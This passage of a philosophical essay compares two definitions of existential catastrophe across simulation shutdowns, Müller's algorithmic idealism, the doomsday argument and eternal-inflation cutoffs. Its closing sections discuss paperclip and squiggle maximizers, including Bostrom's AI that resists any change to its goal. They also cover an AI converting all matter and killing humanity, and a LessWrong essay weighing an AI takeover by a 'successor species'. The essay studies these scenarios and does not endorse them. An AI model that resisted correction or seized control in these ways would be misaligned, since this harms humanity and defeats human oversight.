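Suppose that a simulated civilisation comes to an end in one of these ways:

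- The simulators stop the program while everyone is alive.
- A sudden disaster kills everyone, and the program goes on computing an empty world.
- The world becomes dull, and the simulators stop the program because nothing is happening.

Turchin and colleagues mention versions of all three, though they don't compare them in terms of the two definitions of catastrophe.

If the simulators stop the program while everyone is alive, the termination definition applies and the simple-state definition doesn't, because no later states follow. If the program goes on computing an empty world, both definitions can apply, but perhaps not immediately, since forests might grow over the cities for millions of years before only simple states remained.

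The inhabitants could not tell these two endings apart. Their last experience might be the same in both, and afterwards nobody would be left to compare them. The only difference would be in the simulators' computer, which would either be idle or still simulating the weather on a planet without people. If the empty world is worth nothing, the two endings are also equally bad, as in the equivalence theorem for AIXI. A slow disaster would be different, because people would see it coming.

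A shutdown might not seem instantaneous to those inside the simulation. Turchin and colleagues point out that parts of a computer keep working for a few milliseconds after someone cuts the power, and that time in a simulation may run faster than time outside. If time ran a thousand times faster at each level of nesting, one millisecond in the outermost world would last about 30 years four levels down. Different parts of the simulated world might disappear at different times, and Turchin and colleagues suggest that the stars could disappear first.

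When simulators stop a program because it has become dull, a simple state causes the halt, so the two definitions describe successive stages of one catastrophe. Stopping the program also makes permanent a dullness that might have been temporary. For example, if simulators had stopped our universe while it was still a nearly uniform gas, stars and living things would never have formed.

The simple-state definition leaves open who must find a state uninteresting. In a simulation, the simulators decide what survives, and they may not share our opinion of what is interesting. Turchin and colleagues warn that someone playing our world as a game could end it out of boredom, and they quote the economist Robin Hanson's advice that people who might be simulated should try to be entertaining. A peaceful civilisation full of music and mathematics could bore its simulators into shutting it down, which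 would be a strict halt in a complex world.

### Pauses, reruns and copies

If the definitions cover all of reality, neither applies to a shutdown, because the simulators are still there to observe and compute. An anonymous referee suggested to Greene that a shutdown might therefore be much less bad than the destruction of an unsimulated world. Greene replied that many cosmologists think the universe is infinite and contains other beings just like us, so life would also continue elsewhere if an unsimulated world were destroyed. This seems a fair reply, but the destruction of the simulators' world would still be a larger loss than a shutdown, because it would also end every simulation running there.

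The simulators could also change their minds. Suppose they save the state of the program, switch it off for a million years and then continue from the saved state. The inhabitants' next moment follows from the last one exactly as it would have without the pause, and nothing in their world records the gap. So whether switching off the computer was a strict halt depends on what the simulators do later. As long as they keep the saved state, the end is provisional. Even deleting it might not be final, because if the program is deterministic, they could rerun it from the start and produce the same history, though it is much less clear that the people in the second run would be the same people.

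If the simulators rewound the world by a century to correct an error, everyone born in that century would disappear, and small changes could prevent most of them from being born the second time. Neither definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, because the world would still be full of observers and complexity.

It is even harder to say what a shutdown ends when simulated people have copies in other simulations. Turchin and colleagues imagine ten exact copies of a person, each in a different simulation, and suppose that nine of the simulations stop. Whether that person has survived depends on one's view of personal identity. Research on alternative histories could produce many such copies because it needs many similar simulations.

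Saad describes triggering a shutdown as a long-shot escape from worse catastrophes, and warns that doing so too soon could itself be a catastrophic moral error. Such an escape makes sense only if some futures are worse than none, which conflicts with the assumption that whatever follows a catastrophe has zero value.

### Whether the observer ends with the computer

The physicist Markus Müller has proposed a theory in which a simulated observer does not end when the last computer running it stops for good. In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) takes "What will I see next?" as the basic question of physics, in place of what the world is like. He represents an observer at a given moment by a string of binary digits, the *observer state*, which contains all the observer's memories and present observations, conscious or not. He postulates that this state alone determines the probabilities of the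 next one. Neither the laws of physics nor any particular brain or computer is fundamental in the theory.

Like AIXI's beliefs, the chances come from a preference for short programs. In the simplest version of the theory, the string grows one digit at a time. The chance that the next digit is a 1 is roughly the probability that a universal computer running a random program will print a 1 next, given that it has printed the string so far. After a long run of *n* ones, for example, the chance of a zero is usually on the order of 1/*n*. These probabilities are only beliefs for AIXI, but in Müller's theory they determine what happens to the observer.

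Müller proves that if the shortest program for a world and the observer's place in it is *K* bits long, the observer's experiences have a chance of at least 2⁻ᴷ of settling into the pattern that the world would produce. Simple worlds have short programs, so observers will often seem to live in an external world with simple laws rather than in a private dream. Two observers share a world if its laws give each of them nearly the same chances as the postulate does.

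*Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) applies this to a simulated woman called Charlie, whose world runs on your computer without outside interference. Her observer state contains so much evidence about the laws of her world that her most likely next state is one in which that world continues. If you switch off the computer, the figure on your screen disappears. But the chances of what Charlie experiences next depend on her state, not on your computer, so she goes on experiencing her world. Müller compares the simulation to a "movie" rather than a "zoo", because destroying a film doesn't harm its characters.

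Interfering with the simulation would make more difference than stopping it. If you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, the figure on your screen will be astonished. But nothing in Charlie's observer state made the rabbit likely, so she will probably go on living in a world without one. The figure on your screen now represents a different observer, whom Müller calls a *changeling*.

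Death from causes inside a world is a harder case. In Müller's example, a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob and a 1% chance of missing him. His friend Alice could see either outcome, but Bob has no next state if he dies, so the chances of his possible next states in Alice's world add up to only 1%. Martin and colleagues interpreted such missing probability as death. Müller instead follows Solomonoff and scales up the overall chances until they add up to 100%, so an observer always has a next state.

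This doesn't mean Bob will see the meteorite miss. Alice's world now accounts for so little of what could happen to him that programs for other worlds may determine what he experiences next, and he may leave her world altogether. In the simplest version of the theory he would remember his past, but Müller thinks this is probably an artefact of that version, in which strings never lose a digit. He speculates that the meteorite would erase much of Bob's memory, and that Bob's journey through the possible observer states would then start again.

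The theory has a serious weakness as an argument that observers survive a shutdown, because its postulate that every observer state has a successor rules out an end to experience from the outset. Someone who thinks that Charlie's experience stops will reject the postulate, and the mathematics doesn't force them to accept it. A physicalist can also say that there are no further facts beyond which brains and computers exist. Müller finds it absurd that physics should predict nothing about the outcome of an experiment that a person could actually undergo, such as having their brain scanned and simulated. But a physicalist could answer that the outcome is the simulation itself.

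No one can check the prediction about shutdown from outside, because everyone else will observe the same things whether Charlie's experience continues or stops. Müller argues that we should trust the theory's predictions about private experiences if it succeeds where everyone can check the results, and he counts its explanation of simple laws as one such success. That success gives some support to the theory as a whole, but it doesn't bear directly on what happens to Charlie. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the claim about shutdown as a counterintuitive prediction that depends on the theory, rather than a result from physics or computer science.

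The theory is also unfinished. Its simplest version doesn't allow for forgetting, and Müller is still working on one that does. *A physical version of idealism*, an announcement from his institute, IQOQI Vienna, calls the approach a first blueprint.

If the theory were right, no physical event could satisfy the termination definition, because every observer would always have a next state. The simple-state definition might also be impossible to satisfy. Müller sketches a version of the theory in which an observer visits every possible state infinitely often, so no simple state could be absorbing. In his theory, all possible observer states exist mathematically whatever we do, so he questions the argument for settling the galaxy to create lives that would not otherwise exist. A catastrophe could still destroy the world that observers share.

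Müller also rejects the simulation argument's inference from the number of simulated people to the probability that we are among them, because in his theory the number of copies does not affect what an observer should expect. Without that inference, the argument gives us no reason to fear a shutdown. The doomsday argument, which predicts humanity's end from our place among all the people who will ever live, relies on a similar inference.

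## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is an attempt to predict how long humanity will last from a single fact, our place in the order of human births. Roughly 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century. If trillions more people will follow us, we are among the very first humans, which would be surprising, whereas our place would be fairly ordinary if humanity died out soon. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989.

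*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (Gerig, 2012) introduces the argument with an urn that is equally likely to hold 10 numbered balls or a million. You draw one ball, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that number is one in ten if the urn holds 10 balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so you should be 99.999% sure that it holds 10.

### From a birth rank to a forecast

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) compares two hypotheses. Under *S*, humanity is short-lived and a total of 200 billion people will be born. Under *L*, it is long-lived and the total is 200 trillion, a thousand times as many. Suppose we consider the two equally likely before thinking about our birth rank.

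The argument then relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, which is Bostrom's name for the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers. If there will be *N* people in total, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/*N*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *S* given your rank is

(1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹¹)) / (1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹¹) + 1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹⁴)) = 1000/1001,

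or about 99.9%. A more optimistic starting point doesn't help much. In Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, someone who begins with only a 5% probability for *S* ends up at about 98%. To finish at even odds, you would have to begin with a probability of about one in a thousand.

The forecast is about births, so it doesn't determine how long observers will exist. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the remaining 140 billion births under *S* would take about 930 years. If people lived for 100,000 years, those births would take more than a million years. If people stopped both dying and having children, the last birth could come tomorrow while observers lived on for as long as physics allowed. *S* would then be true without an existential catastrophe under either definition.

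### After the last person

The calculation also leaves out everything that happens after the last person dies. Olum doesn't divide *S* further, but we can split it into one version where the whole universe halts at that moment and another where matter continues to exist without people. Both contain 200 billion people, so both give our birth rank the same probability. If each version starts at 25% and *L* at 50%, *L* falls to 0.1% and each version rises to about 49.95%, so the two versions remain equally likely.

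The two definitions of catastrophe therefore look the same to anyone who counts only observers. The difference between them also has no effect in the equivalence theorem for AIXI, which depends only on rewards, because both endings have a reward of zero.

A universe without observers could still be complex. If only beings with experiences count as observers, a civilisation of unconscious machines could outlast the last observer by a trillion years without changing the result of the doomsday argument. The argument is therefore evidence that observers will come to an end, and it supports a simple future only if complexity always comes with observers.

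### Counting possible people

Olum thinks the argument leaves out a step. If humanity will be a thousand times larger under *L*, there are a thousand times as many chances for you to exist, so your existence favours *L* by a factor of 1,000. Your early birth rank then favours *S* by the same factor. The two shifts cancel, leaving the probabilities you started with. The first shift relies on the *self-indication assumption*, which holds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) had found the same cancellation in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*.

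Olum presents the dispute as a coin toss by God. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom begin at even odds and conclude that the coin almost certainly landed heads. Olum says that before looking at your room number, you should have been 99% confident of tails, because 1,000 of the 1,010 people who might be created belong to that outcome. Learning your room number then brings you back to even odds.

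Olum compares this with an experiment that draws its subjects from a large pool. If the experimenter picks people at random, being picked is evidence that she needed many subjects. If she had decided to include you whatever happened, being picked is no evidence of that, and Leslie and Bostrom are right. But she can't have guaranteed everyone in a thousand rooms a place in the first ten, and God's coin toss treats everyone alike. Olum therefore takes random selection as the better model.

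Olum's other objection is that the doomsday argument would give us paranormal powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and we commit to colonising space if it does. An explosion would then lead to a huge future population, making us unusually early, so by doomsday reasoning it probably won't happen. The plan would even make it less likely that the star had already exploded. Olum reasonably calls this ridiculous.

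The self-indication assumption also has an implausible consequence. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them they don't need to run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Leslie objects for a different reason, that the assumption treats us as if we had been souls waiting for bodies, with a better chance of getting one if there were going to be more bodies.

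Gerig replies to the presumptuous philosopher that extra people make your existence more likely only until it is nearly certain. If there are so many worlds that every possible person almost surely exists somewhere, a theory becomes little more probable by adding more people. This limits how strongly the philosopher can favor theories with more people, but it also stops Olum's cancellation from working, so Gerig thinks the doomsday conclusion returns.

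The factor of 1/*N* is still disputed. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep it. They consider a reasoner, Alice, whose description includes her birth rank, so only one position in history can be hers and a longer history gives her no extra chances to exist. They then treat her as one person selected from all *N*, which introduces the 1/*N*. The statistician Radford Neal leaves out that selection step, and without it her birth rank shows only that *N* is at least that large. Both sides do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether we should think of ourselves as selected from the people who actually exist. The figure of 99.9% depends on the answer, and both answers lead to strange results.

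### Many civilisations

The calculation changes if the universe contains many civilisations. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) suppose that some stay small, that the rest grow *R* times as large, and that we are random samples of everyone who exists. They set aside the self-indication assumption, on which they disagree. Every civilisation has the same number of early members, so being early is no evidence that ours in particular will stay small. Our chance of growing large is the fraction *f* of civilisations that do.

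But we don't know *f*, and our birth rank is evidence about it. If many civilisations grew large, nearly everyone would live in the later stages of one. The probability of being as early as we are is

1 / (1 + *f* × (*R* − 1)).

With *R* at a million, this is 1/2 if one civilisation in a million grows large, but about 1 in 500,000 if half of them do. So our early position is evidence that we live in a universe where almost every civilisation stays small, and ours probably will too.

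How pessimistic we should be depends on what we believed about *f* beforehand. If we considered every value equally likely, our chance of long-term survival would fall from 50% to about 7%. The traditional argument would reduce the same 50% to about one in a million.

Other starting beliefs give a much lower chance of survival. Suppose that half of all civilisations survive each threat they face, that nobody knows how many threats there are, and that *R* is a billion. Gerig and colleagues try two priors for the number of threats. One falls away like a bell curve, so large numbers are extremely unlikely. Under the other, each number of threats is three quarters as likely as the number before it. Both give a survival chance of roughly 40% before we consider our birth rank. Taking birth rank into account lowers it to about 2% with the bell curve and about 4 in a million with the slower decline.

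The gap comes mostly from universes with about 30 threats, where only one civilisation in a billion survives. The slower prior gives exactly 30 threats a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while the bell curve gives it less than 1 in 10¹⁶. Our birth rank can raise the odds of one value of *f* over another by a factor of at most *R*. A factor of a billion makes the 1 in 22,000 dominate the calculation but leaves the bell curve's figure negligible. We have hardly any evidence for choosing between two such priors, so we can't use the universal argument to decide whether to be mildly worried or nearly hopeless.

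### Who belongs to the class

All these calculations need a *reference class*, the set of beings from which you treat yourself as a random sample. The choice of class can change the result greatly, as Olum shows with a variant of the coin toss in which tails produces ten humans in the first ten rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the others. You are a human in room 7. Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning gives heads a probability of 99% if chimpanzees belong to the class and 50% if they don't. It is odd that the probability should depend on whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to count when you already know that you aren't one.

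The same thing happens if we replace the chimpanzees with our successors. In one future, 200 billion humans live and nobody comes after them. In another, the same 200 billion humans are followed by 199.8 trillion minds in machines. If those minds belong to the class, our birth rank favours the first future by a factor of 1,000. If they don't, both futures contain 200 billion members of the class and our birth rank favours neither.

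In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Leslie says there is nothing wrong with counting "much-modified descendants", perhaps with three arms or godlike intelligence, as human, or with refusing to. Brewer and colleagues take a similar view and say that the reference class needs no particular connection to consciousness. The same person can run separate doomsday calculations for *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo* and all mammals. The results don't conflict, because they are about different totals.

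"Doom" in this argument therefore means only the end of the chosen class of observers, so how it relates to the two definitions of existential catastrophe depends on who counts as an observer. If the class contains minds about as complex as ours, it ends if everyone dies. It also ends if our descendants gradually become too simple to qualify, which is close to the simple-state definition, or too intelligent to qualify, which is a catastrophe under neither definition. If the class instead contains every being that has experiences, it ends only when experience does, as the termination definition requires.

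The choice of reference class also affects how alarming the forecast is. Brewer and colleagues warn that the class must be at least as large as the group the question is about. Predicting the end of all observers therefore requires a class that contains all of them, and our rank in that class is not 60 billion. If animals are observers, vastly more observers came before us, and a higher rank predicts a larger number still to come. If there are aliens, we don't know our rank at all. The forecast is most alarming when the class includes only humans, but other observers could still exist after humans are gone.

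### A forecast that time will end

Some cosmologists count observers in an infinite universe, and one version of their method seems to predict that time will stop. They apply it to *eternal inflation*, in which a false vacuum expands so quickly that it gains more volume than it loses to decay. Bubbles of new vacuum, each its own universe, form in it forever.

Anything that can happen then happens infinitely often. Infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so it is unclear what it means to call winning unlikely. This is the *measure problem*. A popular remedy is to apply a *cutoff*, counting only the events in a finite part of spacetime, such as everything before some time *t*, and defining probabilities as ratios of those counts. Many versions then let *t* grow without limit.

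In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) point out that a cutoff interrupts some lives. In their example, every observer looks at a watch at 1 o'clock, looks again at 2 o'clock and then dies. Some observers see 1 o'clock before the cutoff but would see 2 o'clock only after it. If probabilities are just ratios of the events counted before the cutoff, someone who has seen 1 o'clock has less than a 100% chance of seeing 2 o'clock, although nothing physical around them threatens their life.

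One would expect these interrupted lives to become negligible as the cutoff moves later. With a steady birth rate they would. After a thousand hours of steady births, only one observer in a thousand arrived during the last hour. But eternal inflation makes the number of observers grow exponentially. Suppose that the total number ever born doubles every hour. Then half of all observers arrived in the last hour, wherever we put the cutoff, and that half never sees 2 o'clock. In general, for growth at rate *γ* and lives of length Δ*t*, the interrupted fraction is

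1 − exp(−*γ*Δ*t*),

which doesn't contain the cutoff time at all. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, compares this to a population that grows exponentially until doomsday. However late doomsday comes, the same share of everyone who ever lived is alive to meet it.

Bousso and colleagues conclude that we could run into the cutoff ourselves. For the cutoffs that fit observations best, they calculated a 50% chance that time will end within 3.3 or 3.7 billion years, depending on the cutoff. This would be a strict halt in the middle of ordinary life, with no simple state before or after it. They suggest imagining a computer that simulates spacetime up to the cutoff and then stops, so the end of time would resemble the shutdown of a simulation.

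They also argue that the prediction resolves a paradox raised by Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide whether to sleep for a minute or an hour, and the number of such experiments doubles every 59 minutes. Up to any cutoff, twice as many people have woken from short naps as from long ones, so on waking you should be two-thirds confident that your nap was short. This is strange if everyone wakes up, because you have learned nothing new, but it makes sense if time can end, because some of the long sleepers never woke.

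Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, accept the two-thirds figure but not the conclusion that time will end. They compare the cutoff to an upper limit *N* on the whole numbers. About half the numbers up to *N* are too large to double without passing *N*, however large *N* is, yet every whole number can be doubled. On this view, the cutoff is only a tool for calculating ratios, and the odd result about naps reflects a bias towards outcomes that arrive sooner.

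Bousso and colleagues had already argued that the cutoff is more than a tool, because ratios in an infinite universe have no meaning until a cutoff defines them. There is then no complete set of events in which the interrupted lives go on. Guth and Vanchurin answer that the laws of physics already define all the events, just as the rule "add one" defines all the whole numbers. Their argument seems better, since both sides count the same awakenings and get the same two-thirds, so the count can't settle whether time goes on beyond the cutoff. The answer has to come from physics, and nothing in known physics stops time there.

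Another reason to blame the method is that its prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of cutoff. If we set the cutoff by the time on ordinary clocks, time should almost certainly end within the next second. That cutoff has already failed, since we are still here. Bousso and colleagues say that anyone who is sure time can't end should reject one of their assumptions. Freivogel, one of the four who made the prediction, wrote a year later that predicting an end of time with no obvious physical mechanism "seems wrong", though he thought avoiding it would take a radical change of approach. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver told Than (2010), in *Time Will End in Five Billion Years, Physicists Predict*, that he would sooner question the assumptions behind eternal inflation.

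Physicists still use cutoffs because some cutoffs give roughly the right value for the energy of empty space and no replacement is clearly better. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (Olum, 2012) proposes two minimal conditions for any sensible way of assigning these probabilities and proves that in a simple model no method satisfies both. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) still describes the measure problem as unsolved.

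## A universe turned into paperclips

The doomsday argument doesn't identify what would end humanity. One possible cause is an AI that pursues something worthless and is powerful enough to make as much of it as physics allows. In the best-known version, it turns everything within reach into paperclips. The result would be about as dull as heat death, but it would come far sooner, and an intelligent being would have produced it on purpose.

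### From paperclips to squiggles

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Well-meaning programmers might create this one by mistake. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. People would die even if it hated no one, because it would have another use for the matter and energy they live on.

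LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a forum that often discusses AI risk, credits the first mention of the paperclip maximizer to a mailing list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The new name is meant to correct many readers' belief that the story was about an AI that obeyed a careless order to make paperclips. That would be a failure of *outer alignment*, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a failure of *inner alignment*, in which people train the AI for one purpose but it develops a different goal that nobody chose, which a tiny molecular squiggle might happen to satisfy best.

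The squiggles are tiny because a machine that scores one point per object gets ten times as many points from objects a tenth of the size. But Yudkowsky has since said that neither their size nor their simplicity matters. Giant mechanical clocks would be just as bad, in his view, because they would be worthless even to someone with very broad ideas of what is valuable. He guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. A universe rebuilt to suit such goals might be worthless but complex, and in that case the simple-state definition would not apply to it.

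### Why one missing value could empty the future

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a worthless future is in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He leaves most of the support to hundreds of earlier posts, but the argument has roughly four premises:

1. Human values are a product of the particular way humans evolved, so most possible minds don't share them.
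2. A mind with other goals won't correct them, because it judges any change by the goals it already has.
3. Valuable things come about only when someone who values them works to create them.
4. Human values have several parts, and there are some parts whose loss would by itself make the future worthless.

If the first three premises are true, an AI with arbitrary goals will produce very little that we care about. The fourth extends this conclusion to AIs whose values almost match ours, such as an AI with every human value except one.

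Yudkowsky's main example of the missing value is boredom. An AI that shared all our values except the dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being doesn't need something like boredom to discover better options, because an efficient mind explores only as much as it has to, then spends the rest of its time on the best option it has found.

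A small calculation, which is not in his essay, shows how quickly exploration stops paying. Suppose a mind has *T* moments to fill, and that the experiences it could try have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It tries *k* of them, which are worth 1/2 each on average, and repeats the best one for the remaining *T* − *k* moments. The best of *k* has an average value of *k*/(*k* + 1), so the expected total is

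*k*/2 + (*T* − *k*) × *k*/(*k* + 1),

which is largest when *k* is about √(2*T*). With a million moments, the mind should try about 1,400 experiences and spend the other 99.86% of its time on repetition. With a trillion moments, it should try about 1.4 million, which is only about one moment in 700,000. The longer the future, the more repetitive it gets.

This assumes that a good experience stays equally good and that nothing else changes. If rivals kept inventing things, the best option would become outdated and exploring would remain useful, so a mind under competition might stay curious without enjoying novelty for its own sake. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a medium chance of having humanlike boredom and a paperclip maximizer a low one. Another participant complained, with some justification, that he hadn't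 supported these ratings with arguments.

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and he thinks losing any of them would remove most of the future's expected value. This is plausible for consciousness, since without it there may be nobody for whom anything is good. It is less obvious for boredom, because some people would welcome a wonderful moment that never ended.

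The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had read all the posts and still rejected the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky only because we judge it by the values it gave us. But a paperclip maximizer could call its own origin lucky for the same reason, so "worth" in the essay has to mean worth to us. People's values also differ, and another participant pointed out that a future built on human values could still horrify some humans, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips.

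### Before and after the conversion

In this scenario, the machine has killed everyone and is taking apart the solar system. Yudkowsky calls such a future dull, but a participant in *What is human morals and metamorals?* asked how mastering nanotechnology, fusion and the dismantling of planets could be dull. This work takes an enormous amount of complex computation. The machine is also an observer in the sense that it gathers and uses information. No one knows whether it has experiences, though Yudkowsky gave it a medium chance of having something like pleasure and pain.

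A paperclip maximizer might not be the only observer left after it destroyed humanity. The forum post *Our Reality* suggests that it would simulate many young civilisations to learn what kinds of rival AI it might meet in space, and that we are probably in one of these simulations. The second claim relies on a long chain of guesses, but the first requires only that the simulations be useful. If the simulated people were conscious, beings with experiences would still exist inside the AI after humanity was gone. The post also mentions that efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers.

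Neither definition applies while the conversion is running, even though humanity is dead. This stage could last more than ten billion years, because the machine would need that long to reach a galaxy now ten billion light years away, even at nearly the speed of light. A definition that dates the catastrophe to the end of the conversion would be of little use to anyone trying to prevent it.

Once everything is paperclips, both definitions apply, because no observers or complex computation remain and the world continues only as paperclips drifting through space. But this requires the machine to turn itself into paperclips too, which depends on its exact goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the machine can use its own computers as the last of the raw material. If the goal is for as many as possible to exist at all times, it has to keep guarding them against collisions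 and decay. It might also never be certain of its count, and use any spare resources to check again.

Neither definition would apply if a machine stayed on guard, even if it had turned 99.9% of all matter into paperclips. Boltzmann brains caused a similar problem for heat death, and one remedy was to ignore observers that don't last long enough to learn anything. That remedy doesn't work here, because the machine could last as long as its energy did and might learn a great deal.

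A universe turned into paperclips also tests the assumption that whatever follows a catastrophe is worth nothing. *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* discusses whether such a universe would be preferable to one without paperclips. One participant would rather have the paperclips, as a sign that humans once existed, but would prefer the alternative if it contained life somewhere between trilobites and australopithecines, the apelike relatives of early humans. This preference is a matter of taste, as the participant more or less admits, and it suggests that the paperclips are worth very little either way.

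### What has to be simple

The simple-state definition refers to the states a world produces, so it is most naturally read as requiring the product to be simple. A universe of paperclips meets this requirement easily, because "paperclips everywhere" describes nearly everything in it. But an AI's product could be computation. In an example from LessWrong, an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, converts all available matter into computers. If its goal were instead to prove as many theorems as possible, it would fill the universe with complex computation for as long as there was energy. Humanity would be extinct, as in the paperclip case, but neither definition would apply until the energy ran out.

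The process is not simple during the conversion in either case. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips still has to solve difficult engineering problems for billions of years.

The remaining possibility is that the machine's goal is what counts as simple. The goal is simple from the start, so this reading dates the catastrophe to about the time when the machine takes control, as most people would. But a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple world. Venkat Arun, of the University of Texas at Austin, compares paperclip production to evolution, which in effect had only the goal of reproduction but led to science, friendship and music. He thinks that machines committed to making paperclips might likewise form lasting partnerships and communities, and might even wonder whether there is iron beyond the solar system.

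Arun's comparison assumes that no central authority enforces the goal. Without one, machines that put a little more effort into copying themselves would become more common, and natural selection would gradually replace the original goal. A participant in the discussion of *Value is Fragile* similarly argued that an AI can relentlessly pursue one goal only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. It would also have to keep its distant copies pursuing the same goal, even though messages between them could take billions of years to arrive.

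A rich society of machines is not necessarily good for us, because an AI could easily be interesting and still kill everyone. The short story *The Last Paperclip* tries to make the best case for calling a superintelligent AI "aligned by definition" if all we ask is that it be interesting, but it doesn't recommend building a paperclip maximizer.

The product therefore seems the right thing to measure, even though it gives the wrong date. Dating the catastrophe to when the simple future becomes inevitable can put it far too early. The five-state Turing machine Skelet #1 is lively for more than 10⁵¹ steps, but its rules determine from the first step that it will end up repeating itself. Likewise, if heat death is inevitable, the universe's catastrophe happened when it began. To avoid that result, we would have to compare the paperclip machine's future with the one we could otherwise have had,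 which is Bostrom's and Ord's idea of lost potential again.

### A successor species

Under both definitions, it also doesn't matter who inherits the world, as long as someone does. A 2025 essay on LessWrong argues that it matters enormously. People who work on AI risk often ask each other for a single probability of "doom", but the essay's author declines to give one because the word covers everything from a loss of human purpose to torture by machines. In two of these outcomes, AI kills everyone. In one, the killers are a *successor species* of humanlike minds, trained on human culture, who go on to settle the universe. The author values that future at 70% of what humanity could have achieved. In the other, a paperclipper kills everyone and nothing of value follows.

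The essay illustrates the difference with two buttons:

- Button one, which represents a thirty-year pause in AI development, carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and leaves the survivors without industry for the rest of their history.
- Button two carries a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a successor species settles the universe.

A world without industry might support 580 million people for a million years, or 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years of life. The author compares this with Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across space could have at least 10³⁴ years of life. Nearly all the value is therefore lost if button one goes wrong. If we count the best human future as 1, the expected loss is about 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 for button one and 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 for button two. The author would press button two, but says that deliberately bringing about such a takeover would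 be an atrocity.

The author would switch to button one if button two produced a paperclipper. But the expected loss from button two would then rise only to 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, still less than button one's 0.15. Someone who prefers button one must have another reason, such as wanting at least some people to survive. Or they may worry that a paperclipper would also destroy alien civilisations, while a ruined humanity would leave them alone.

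Neither the termination definition nor the simple-state definition would apply soon after either button went wrong, because the survivors of the nuclear war and the successors would still be observers. Bostrom's definition of existential risk handles these cases better. The war would qualify because it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. The successors would count as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so their takeover need not be an existential catastrophe unless their future fell far enough short of ours. A paperclipper is presumably also intelligent and from Earth, but turning the universe into paperclips is not the *desirable* future development that Bostrom's definition requires.

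How much comfort to take from the successor species depends on how likely AI is to resemble it. The author gives probabilities for six traits:

| Trait | Probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There are many separate minds | 90% |
| They care about each other, if they want to have fun | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
| They don't tamper with their own rewards | 80% |
| They keep learning | 90% |

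Multiplying these gives about 46%, which the author lowers to one third because the list is incomplete. For the paperclipper, the author multiplies the chances that each trait is missing and gets 4 in 10 million. This seems extreme to the author, who settles on "sub 1%" instead.

Several readers correctly objected that the second calculation gives the chance that all six traits are missing at once. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, losing one trait may be enough, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.46, or 54%. Both calculations also treat the traits as independent, which they surely aren't. Another reader observed that a paperclipper could have all the traits on the list. A community of conscious machines that learned, avoided loops and cooperated well could still devote itself to making paperclips.

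The figure of 70% faces a similar objection. One reader thought it at least ten times too high, because a future is often only as good as the human value it satisfies least. Suppose a future fully satisfies four of our values and completely neglects a fifth. It scores 80% if we take the average, but zero if we take the minimum. Neither rule seems right for every value. A future without humour would be poorer but hardly worthless, while one without consciousness might well be worthless. The successors' future could therefore have most of the value of ours or almost none of it, depending on which values they lacked.

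### Whether today's AI would want only one thing

The idea of the paperclipper dates from a time when people expected an advanced AI to be mainly a powerful search for plans, with a goal that programmers had to write in code. Nobody knew how to write "happiness" in code. Today's language models first learn to predict human text, and they pick up human concepts in the process. The LessWrong essay also cites evidence that different models come to represent the world in similar ways, and concludes that the first very capable AIs probably won't be paperclippers.

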